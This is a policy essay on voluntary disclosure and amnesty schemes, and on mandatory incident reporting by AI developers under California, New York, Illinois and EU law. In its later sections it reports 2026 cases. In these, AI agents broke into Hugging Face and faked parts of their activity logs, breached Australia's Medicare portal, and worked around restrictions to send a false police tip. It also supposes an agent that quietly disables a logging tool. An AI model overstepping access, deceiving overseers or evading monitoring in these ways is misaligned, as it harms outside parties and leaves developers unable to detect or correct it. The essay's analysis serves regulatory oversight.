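Pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver, according to the pilots' association AOPA. This is one reason the number of reports can't measure how often mistakes happen. Pilots have more reason to report an error if a controller noticed it than if nobody saw it. Several people may also report the same event.

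Trends in the number of reports can mislead for the same reason as trends in surveys of AI use. If new radar software makes pilots expect the FAA to notice their errors, they may file more reports even if they make fewer errors.

The reports can still reveal an unknown hazard and explain how it arose. But there is little evidence on how many of these reports pilots would have filed without the waiver. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 government audit which found that, almost 30 years after the system began, neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating its effectiveness.

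### Companies that report their own pollution

Researchers know more about the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 policy for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. EPA penalties generally have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions avoids the first part, but EPA can still collect the second.

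Suppose a company saved $30,000 by skipping water tests, and would normally owe that amount plus a $100,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If it discovers the violation in an internal audit and reports it, EPA waives the $100,000 and the company owes only $30,000. If it discovers the violation by chance and reports it, EPA waives 75% of the $100,000 and the company owes $55,000. Either way, it gains nothing by deliberately skipping tests and confessing later. This follows the logic of reduced sanctions described earlier.

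The company must report within 21 days of discovering the violation, and before a regulator would probably have found it. In most cases it has 60 days to correct the problem. Violations that caused serious harm and recent repeat violations don't qualify.

Toffel and Short report that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The policy is still in use. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities.

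Facilities seem more likely to report their own violations if they expect an inspection. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, analysed records for 630,862 facilities subject to hazardous-waste rules. Those that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose a violation. Stafford's analysis could not rule out that frequently inspected facilities also had more violations to disclose.

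*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that did not use it but whose violations were discovered anyway. However, regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so the second group had probably faced more inspections than most companies, which could hide an effect. Stafford's comparison with all regulated facilities is better evidence on this point.

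Most of what companies disclosed was relatively minor. Stafford cites Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), who found that over 90% of disclosures from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and recordkeeping. The violations that regulators found themselves were very different. Reporting violations can matter, since they include failing to tell the government about toxic emissions. But a regulator that relied on disclosures would have had a misleading picture of what companies were doing wrong.

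This is partly because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and offers little to a company whose penalty consists mainly of the money it saved by not complying. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested that companies might confess to small violations to distract regulators from larger ones, the tactic Kaplow and Shavell tried to counter in their model.

That tactic would work only if regulators trusted companies more after they disclosed violations. EPA doesn't promise fewer inspections in return for disclosure. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, but another said he would expect to find more mistakes there.

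Inspections fell after disclosure, but researchers disagree about which facilities benefited. Stafford estimated how likely facilities were to be inspected in 2002, comparing those that had disclosed a violation in 2001 with those that had not. Toffel and Short studied air-pollution inspections over a longer period. They matched 688 facilities that disclosed violations with about 19,300 non-disclosing facilities in the same industries with identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. They also counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks.

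| Change after disclosure | Clean record | Record of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hazardous-waste inspection the next year (Stafford) | Fell from 1.57% to 0.12% | Fell from 15.33% to 0.08% |
| Number of air-pollution inspections (Toffel and Short) | Fell 23% | No clear change |
| Number of accidental releases (Toffel and Short) | Fell 23% | No clear change |

Stafford estimates that a company with a bad record could almost eliminate its risk of inspection by confessing to a minor violation. Toffel and Short's results suggest instead that regulators reduced inspections only where performance had improved. Only about 300 facilities in Stafford's data disclosed anything in 2001, so her exact percentages are uncertain. Responses may also have varied between regulators.

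The fall in accidental releases doesn't prove that disclosing made facilities safer. A facility with a new, more careful manager might have both disclosed old violations and had fewer accidents, and matching on past records would not reveal this. Facilities also report the release figures themselves, to a national inventory. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) still concluded that the facilities had improved and that the lighter scrutiny seemed warranted.

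### Offshore accounts

From March to October 2009, the US tax agency, the IRS, offered an amnesty to Americans who had hidden money abroad. Participants had to pay the taxes they owed and a reduced penalty, but they avoided prosecution.

Hiding money was also becoming riskier. In July 2008, a judge had authorised the IRS to demand information about the American customers of UBS, a Swiss bank. UBS had about 52,000 such customers and agreed to identify 4,450 of them under a settlement with the Swiss government. The United States was also signing agreements to exchange information with several tax havens.

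*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) used tax records to study how people responded to the enforcement campaign. Americans must file a form each year if their foreign accounts hold more than $10,000 in total. About 40,000 US residents filed it for the first time in each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did so in 2009. The researchers attribute the extra 50,000 or so to the campaign. Those people disclosed accounts worth about $100 billion, and the government collected an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion more in tax each year.

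The pattern of first-time filings in 2009 suggests that people were reporting accounts they had previously hidden, though some may have just opened their first foreign account for ordinary reasons. First-time filings for accounts in the Cayman Islands, a tax haven, rose from about 300 to 4,500. First-time filings by Americans living abroad, who often need a foreign account for everyday use, did not rise comparably.

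Only about 15,000 of the first-time filers used the amnesty. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that another 35,000 started declaring their accounts without admitting their past evasion. These filers avoided back taxes and penalties but risked prosecution if the IRS later discovered that evasion. People with large accounts, or accounts in Switzerland, had more to fear from the IRS and were more likely to choose the amnesty.

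These "quiet disclosures" matter when designing an amnesty because a person may be willing to tell the truth about the present but not the past. The IRS got much of the future tax revenue it wanted, but a regulator trying to find out how past incidents happened would have learned little from most of these people.

The main limitation is that the IRS offered leniency and pursued the banks at the same time, so the study can't show how many people would have come forward under either policy alone. Johannesen and colleagues cite an estimate that US households held about $1 trillion offshore, ten times what the two policies together uncovered. Other research they cite found that some account holders responded to enforcement by moving money to less cooperative havens or hiding it behind shell companies.

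The amnesty may also have encouraged new evasion. Langenmayr (2015) compared American deposits in tax havens with a control group constructed to resemble them. American deposits rose relative to the control group in 2009, and Langenmayr interprets this as an effect of the amnesty. The amnesty may have had this effect because people expected another one later. Disclosures could have risen at the same time because some people came forward while others hid more.

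Repeating an amnesty makes people more likely to wait for the next one. Many US states have held several tax amnesties. Luitel and Sobel (2007), in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties*, found that additional amnesties raised less money in the short run and led to larger losses later. States may repeat amnesties when their finances are already getting worse, which makes it harder to tell whether the amnesties caused the losses.

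The IRS reduced the incentive to delay disclosing offshore accounts by raising the main penalty with each new programme. In 2009 the penalty was 20% of the hidden accounts' highest value. It rose to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. Someone whose hidden account peaked at $1 million would have paid $75,000 more in 2012 than in 2009.

### Making companies race to confess

Companies in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted amnesty to the first company that confesses and cooperates, if no investigation has begun. The other members still face punishment, so each company has a reason to confess first.

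Suppose a company would pay a $100 million fine if the authorities discovered its cartel, and it puts the chance of that at 5%. Its expected fine is $5 million. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will confess first, its expected fine rises to $33.5 million, even though the authorities are no better at investigating. An amnesty for the first to confess creates this added risk itself, whereas the EPA and FAA policies mostly depend on detection by someone else.

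The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered. If discoveries fall, there may be fewer cartels, or the authorities may be finding a smaller share of them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore modelled how discoveries should change over time. If leniency exposes more cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level because there are fewer cartels.

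Miller tested the model on 20 years of US cases and found results consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. This is better evidence than a count of confessions, but it comes from one policy change in one country. Higher fines or more active investigators around the same time could have had similar effects.

Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder. The data ended in 2003, too soon to assess the Commission's major revision of the programme in 2002. The American and European results may therefore reflect differences between the programmes, and a regulator shouldn't assume that every offer of leniency will work as well as the American one.

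Laboratory experiments generally support the idea that leniency discourages cartels, although in some of them the cartels that still formed charged higher prices. Leniency can also backfire if the authorities are so busy with confessions that they investigate less by other means, because companies that don't confess would then have less to fear.

The race depends on several parties knowing the same secret and being able to expose one another. That may be true when an AI developer, a contractor and a customer all know about an incident, but it rarely is for an employee working alone with a chatbot.

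### When staff don't recognise what they should report

Hospitals have tried to make it safer for staff to admit mistakes. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs arranged for NASA to run a confidential reporting system for the department's hospitals, modelled on the one for pilots.

In *Learning From Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Better-led units had higher recorded error rates, contrary to her expectation, probably because their staff felt more able to discuss mistakes. An observer who did not know the error rates found that the units differed in how openly people talked about errors, and the more open units tended to have higher recorded rates.

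With only eight units and no random assignment of managers, this study can't establish how much a non-punitive policy would increase reporting. But it shows why a hospital should not punish a unit for reporting more errors than others. Doing so would penalise the candid units and teach them to report less.

Even when staff are less afraid to report, many events still go unreported. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a separate review of patients' medical records. Staff had reported only an estimated 14% of the harmful events experienced by hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They had not thought that most of the other events needed reporting.

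The hospitals needed clearer instructions about what counted as a harmful event. A promise not to punish anyone would not have produced the missing reports. The 14% figure does not measure concealment, and neither does a gap between a survey and a usage log.

### Whether people can trust the promise

People deciding whether to confess have to consider what they would lose if the organisation broke its promise. Suppose an employee would lose $50,000 if her employer dismissed her for using a banned AI tool. The employer promises immunity, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will dismiss her anyway, so confessing has an expected cost of $5,000. If she thinks the employer has only a 5% chance of finding out on its own, silence has an expected cost of $2,500, so she will probably not confess.

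Suppose an employee places no value on honesty, and that being caught would harm her as much as confessing and having her employer break its promise of amnesty. She will confess only if she thinks her employer is no more likely to break its promise than to catch her. Employees therefore need to trust the promise more when they are less likely to be caught.

Promises of amnesty are sometimes withdrawn. In 2003, the US Justice Department granted the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen conditional amnesty for reporting a cartel. It withdrew the amnesty the following year, alleging that the company had continued to collude after discovering the cartel, and later brought charges. A judge dismissed them in 2007, but by then the company had spent years fighting a prosecution it thought it had avoided. Both sides said they had kept to the agreement, which suggests that a safe harbour should define in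 advance what would end the protection and who would decide.

Doubts about protection can also stop a reporting system. In 2008, American Airlines' safety reporting programme for pilots lapsed because the airline and the pilots' union could not agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline. This was a dispute over terms, so we can't infer from it how many pilots would have stopped reporting after a proven breach.

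NASA's aviation reporting system avoids much of this problem. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for pilots' names, and pilots don't have to rely on that promise alone because NASA soon no longer has the names. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, so the system provides no evidence of how quickly reporting would recover from one.

### Amnesties for undeclared AI use

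An employer could declare an amnesty for staff who have used AI without permission, or approve tools that staff already want to use. JPMorgan Chase, for example, restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in 2023 and began giving them its own AI assistant in 2024.

No published study appears to measure how much either approach increases admissions of earlier, undeclared use. Sign-ups for an approved tool do not measure this, because some people will be new to AI and others will switch from a banned tool without admitting they had used it, like the taxpayers who quietly began declaring their accounts.

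An employer that only wants to choose software or keep future data on a secure system can make the switch without asking who used ChatGPT last year. But if it needs to know whether staff uploaded customer records to a public chatbot, it has to persuade them to talk about what they did.

If an employer's amnesty excluded anyone who exposed confidential data, as the FAA excludes accidents and the EPA excludes serious harm, it would leave out the employees whose information the employer most needs. The employer would then probably hear mainly about harmless uses, and a lack of serious reports would not show that no serious incidents had occurred. Covering accidental exposure while excluding deliberate theft would give more of these employees a reason to come forward.

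An outside firm could also copy the stamped strip. An employee would tell the firm what happened and get a dated receipt. She would remain anonymous unless her employer later discovered the incident and tried to discipline her. This would work less well if the employer had to act on a specific leak, because the details it needed might identify her.

An employer could measure the effect of an amnesty by offering it to some departments first. Suppose a company with 40 departments randomly selects 20 and promises their staff immunity for using any unapproved AI tool they list within a month. It asks staff in the other 20 for the same list without the promise. If 15% of staff in the first group and 6% in the second list a tool, the promise probably increased admissions by about 9 percentage points.

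That comparison would not show how many people stayed silent. If a separate anonymous survey put true use at 40% in both groups, the amnesty would still have missed more than half of the users. Repeating the survey six months later could show whether unapproved use had grown faster in the departments that received the amnesty, which would suggest that staff expected the employer to forgive them again.

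## Deciding what AI developers must report to regulators

An amnesty or safe harbour lets whoever has something to lose by reporting decide whether to report. Lawmakers can instead make reporting compulsory, as California, New York, Illinois and the EU have done for developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

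### What the laws require

The table compares the three state laws with the EU rules. It takes the state laws from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives staff at AI companies a summary of the EU rules.

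| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate the model in New York | The same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
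| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
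| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | The same, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework | As in California, with New York's amounts | As in California, with Illinois's amounts | The same; also covers incomplete information |

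All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The states define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
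- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

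Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower section has its own definition, which also counts property damage from such a theft.

The EU's reporting threshold is lower, and one death can be enough to meet it. The reportable harms listed in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) are death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

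The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but these laws set no penalty for failing to do so. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU maximum for the same company would be about $15 million.

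For reporting rules to work, developers must also expect violations to be discovered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

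A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' reporting rules and give developers 72 hours to report. It would also require a report whenever someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

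### Where the developer's judgement comes in

A developer has to decide whether an event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, but the state laws do not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". Suppose an agent switches off a logging tool that was slowing it down and mentions this near the end of a long summary. One engineer may think the agent got around the company's monitoring, while another may think it fixed a technical problem and said so. If the company agrees with the second engineer, it has nothing to report, and the state will probably never learn about the first engineer's view.

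Arnold and Llerena object that without further investigation, a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public. They think it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce.

EU developers have a similar problem. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the draft covers "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the EU AI Act, and doesn't address the reporting duty on providers of the most capable models. Those providers can use the draft only as a reference point.

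The developer's judgement also affects when a report is due. Suppose an engineer has enough evidence by March 5 to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and the company's lawyers agree on March 25. In Illinois, the report is due on March 8. In California, it is due 15 days after "discovering" the incident, which could mean March 20 if the engineer's belief counts as discovery, or April 9 if the lawyers' agreement does. New York's law mentions both determining that an incident occurred and reasonably believing that one did, but doesn't say which applies if they happen on different days, so a developer could argue for March 28 instead of March 8.

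None of the state laws sets a deadline for investigating the first alert, so a company that investigates slowly can report later. Large developers must publish and follow procedures for identifying critical safety incidents, but they write those procedures themselves. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to also look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

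Finally, the developer chooses what to put in the report. The states ask for little beyond a "short and plain statement" of what happened. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a developer could write, "During an internal evaluation, AI agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The access has ended." This would be true, short and plain. But it would leave out most of what Arnold and Llerena think policymakers need to know, such as:

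- how difficult it was for the agents to leave the test environment
- what instructions and incentives the developer had given them
- how long the developer took to notice
- whether there had been similar incidents before

Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, it must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It also has to explain the chain of events and the root cause. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

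The states' rules on false statements don't fully solve the problem of selective summaries. They cover only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its safety framework, and they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They might not cover a misleading account of how quickly a company noticed a minor breach.

### Why an absence of reports says little

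If an event falls outside the definition of a reportable event, a developer can lawfully say nothing. A regulator may then receive no reports in a year with many incidents, even if every developer obeys the law.

The table shows how likely this is if each incident has the same chance of meeting the definition, independently of the others, and developers report every incident that meets it.

| Incidents in a year | No reports if 2% qualify | No reports if 20% qualify | No reports if 50% qualify |
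|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 67% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Suppose a regulator initially thinks that 5 incidents and 50 incidents in a year are equally likely. If 2% of incidents meet the states' definition of a reportable incident, a year without reports lowers the probability of 50 incidents only from 50% to 29%. If 20% meet it, a year without reports almost rules out 50 incidents. Nobody knows the real share, but the definition requires injury or increased catastrophic risk, which suggests that the share is small.

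California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. If the first summary lists no critical safety incidents, that will not show that developers had none, or that they broke the law by hiding them. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a victim could supply information that the developer was not required to give. However, the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

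### Four cases from 2026

**Hugging Face.** Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the attackers on July 21. OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. It had detected irregular activity weeks before the 18-day period that it later let outside researchers examine, but this doesn't show that it knew its agents had broken into another company's systems.

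California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to adopt SB 53 instead of his broader earlier bill, which the governor had vetoed.

Nobody was injured, so only the part of the definition about deception could have applied. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the incident in July, public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests probably did not apply either, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would attack a real company.

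The requirement for "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading a developer's control. But the law also requires a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial harm, and Arnold and Llerena consider it far removed from such a disaster. Someone could reasonably reply that agents that attack one company without instructions might do much more damage elsewhere, so California's reading is defensible, but others are possible.

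The EU position is also unclear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased. Yet Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. Even if the Act covers both models, the reporting duty applies only if the harm to Hugging Face was serious.

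OpenAI stayed silent for months about an incident in which its agents used a German wiki. It eventually filed a serious-incident report with the EU, though Hennis thinks it may not have had to. Misuse of a wiki doesn't obviously cause the kinds of serious harm that the Act lists. If this incident did cause such harm, OpenAI's delay was far longer than any deadline in the code it had signed. Otherwise, OpenAI could lawfully have never reported it. California's definition would have required injury or increased catastrophic risk, as in the Hugging Face case.

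An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI told the government in September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI had discovered the breach about a month earlier. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 isn't limited to incidents in California, so a breach in Australia could be reportable if it met the law's definition. The Australian breach apparently hurt nobody, so the obstacles to meeting that definition were much the same as in the Hugging Face case. If the law had applied, a month's delay would have been about twice what it allows, and OpenAI would have owed the report to California rather than to Australia. None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify the people or governments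 its model has harmed, except where there is an imminent danger to life or health.

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

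In one case in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The developer may not have known about the tip for part of that time.

No state reporting duty seems to have applied to that tip. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the laws require reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving other models, but don't require it. Even if Haiku was above that threshold, a false tip that hurt nobody would not have met the definition of a critical safety incident.

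### How much voluntary publication proves

Developers disclosed several of these incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. This is some evidence of candour, but it is weaker if outsiders would have found out anyway.

A developer's public account of an incident is stronger evidence of candor when nobody else has noticed the incident. Suppose half of developers are candid and half are secretive. After an outsider exposes an incident, candid developers might publish their own account 95% of the time and secretive ones 80% of the time, because silence would now look worse. Seeing such an account raises the probability that a developer is candid only from 50% to 54%. If nobody else has noticed the incident, candid developers might publish an account 80% of the time and secretive ones 20%, so seeing one raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

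OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face is closer to the first situation. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had good reason to look for the attacker. OpenAI may have wanted to be open, or it may have expected someone to identify its agents soon. Readers can't tell from the statement which motive it had.

Anthropic's account of the police tip is better evidence of candour, because police would have had little reason to connect a spam message with an AI company. OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach is also better evidence if Australia had not detected the breach, although OpenAI's delay weakens it.

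There are several possible reasons why both companies made these disclosures after the Hugging Face attack. Matias and Zhang say that the attack led AI companies to discover incidents they had previously missed. If so, the companies may not have been concealing these incidents before they published them. The attack also drew the attention of journalists and regulators, which made exposure more likely. Once one company has admitted such an incident, others may lose less by admitting their own.

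Developers' voluntary reporting before these incidents also gives reason for caution. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did regularly publish reports on criminals and other outsiders who had misused their products. Such reports can be useful, but they are less damaging to a developer than admitting that its own agents misbehaved, because they show the company catching other people's misconduct.

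A reader also can't tell what share of its incidents a developer has published. A developer that publishes ten minor incidents and hides a serious one may look more open than a developer that had only two incidents and published both.

### Whether to broaden the triggers

Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks. This could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures. At a minimum, they would require developers to report stolen models and loss of control before anyone is hurt. They point out that the government will probably know about a mass-casualty incident without a report.

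They also think a light reporting duty can reasonably cover more events than a demanding one. A developer that only has to send a date and a paragraph doesn't need much protection from having to file unnecessary reports. For less urgent incidents, they suggest periodic reports, so that staff can deal with the problem before writing about it.

Some support for changing the law comes from the industry. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". This could be compatible with OpenAI's interests, since a company that already faces investigations may prefer its competitors to have the same duties.

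One objection to broader triggers is that they would produce defensive reports. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual turnover thinks there is a 30% chance that an incident is legally reportable, and a 20% chance that the regulator will learn of it if the company stays silent. The expected cost of silence is up to $36 million under the maximum EU fine of $600 million, compared with $60,000 under California's $1 million penalty. The company may therefore file in Europe even if it thinks the law probably doesn't require it to.

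OpenAI may have filed its report on the German wiki mainly to protect itself. Even if it did, the AI Office learned something it might otherwise have missed. But a company that files for this reason has an incentive to let lawyers remove anything that could help an investigator.

Regulators could also receive more reports than they can use. Suppose a state agency can study 100 reports a year in depth. A narrow reporting trigger produces 2 reports, both important, while a broad one produces 1,000, of which 30 are important. If the agency picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, it will study about 3 important ones, only one more than under the narrow trigger. The broad trigger helps much more if staff can sort the reports using facts that developers state on the form, for example whether an agent acted outside its permitted environment, whether it affected outsiders and how long it went unnoticed.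 If sorting put half of the important reports among the 100 that staff studied, they would see 15.

The EPA's experience partly supports this objection, since most of the violations companies disclosed to it were minor. But those companies could choose which violations to reveal. A mandatory trigger should leave them less choice if it is clear. Vague wording can also lead to too few reports, as the hospital example suggests.

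More seriously, a broad trigger gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. If developers must report every escape from a test environment, a company with good monitoring may look more dangerous than a careless competitor, just as the better-led hospital units seemed to make more errors. A developer could also train its models in a way that stops only the escapes it can detect. Reports would then fall whether the models had become safer or just better at hiding their escapes. Minimum standards for monitoring would reduce this problem.

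The 2026 cases make the state's current definition look too narrow. A short notice about each would have been a small burden on the developers, and in the Medicare and police cases the affected authorities could have been warned sooner if the state had passed the notice on. The objections are stronger against long reports and vague wording than against brief notices of specific events. The criterion "an agent accessed a computer system without its owner's permission" is easier to apply than "a model demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk", because the developer doesn't have to judge the model's intentions or predict a disaster.

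California's officials can't easily make this change themselves. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that review doesn't cover "critical safety incident". New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements through its own rules. Unless it adopts some, New York and Illinois will provide little evidence about broader triggers, because they have adopted California's definition. If enough incidents qualify, they will show whether a 72-hour deadline brings in reports faster than a 15-day one.

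## Protecting companies and employees who report

A law can require a developer to report an incident, but the developer still decides how much detail to include. It will include less if regulators, competitors or people suing it can use those details against it. Lawmakers can limit how others may use a report, and they can protect employees who report what their company leaves out.

### What each protection covers

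A rule can offer a company five main protections, and each removes only part of the cost of disclosure.

| Protection | Cost it removes | Costs it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Bad publicity and lost customers, unless the news gets out another way | Fines and lawsuits |
| Bar on use in enforcement | Fines that a regulator could impose only with the report's help | Fines based on other evidence, lawsuits, publicity |
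| Bar on use in private lawsuits | Damages that people could win only with the report's help | Damages based on other evidence, fines, publicity |
| Protection of trade secrets | Competitors learning technical details | Fines, lawsuits, publicity |
| Antitrust cover | Prosecution for sharing safety information with competitors | Fines and lawsuits over the incident, publicity |

A developer that reports an incident to one agency in confidence may still have to disclose it elsewhere. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point out that US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people if a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal data.

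Barring the use of a company's report in court may not help the company much once the incident is public. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents, including the false tip to Philadelphia police that Anthropic had itself disclosed. The plaintiffs cite news coverage of the tip, so they would not have needed Anthropic's account. Only keeping the tip secret from the public would have protected the company.

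Antitrust protection matters when companies share information with competitors. If six developers warn one another about a dangerous capability and all then delay their next model, a regulator may suspect an agreement to restrict competition. Even a small risk of investigation can discourage such warnings. But overly broad protection could shield a cartel, so an exemption should apply to safety information and exclude agreements on prices or release dates.

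### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a payroll company and copies its customer records. The developer will pay $50 million in fines and damages if investigators or the payroll company can prove it was careless. If the developer doesn't report the break-in, they have a 20% chance of proving this, and if they do, the developer will pay another $1 million for not reporting it.

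| What the developer does | Chance that others prove carelessness | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 20% | $10.2 million |
| Reports with no protection | 90% | $45 million |
| Reports, and nobody can use the report as evidence | 35% | $17.5 million |
| Reports, and nobody can use the report or evidence found through it | 20% | $10 million |
| Reports, and the rule waives all liability | Irrelevant | $0 |

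Without protection, reporting costs the developer over four times as much as staying silent. Keeping the report out of court lowers that cost, but investigators can still use the report to decide which logs to demand and which engineers to question. In this example, those leads raise the investigators' chance of success from 20% to 35%, so the developer still does better by staying silent. Lawmakers could change that by raising the penalty for silence to at least $37.5 million.

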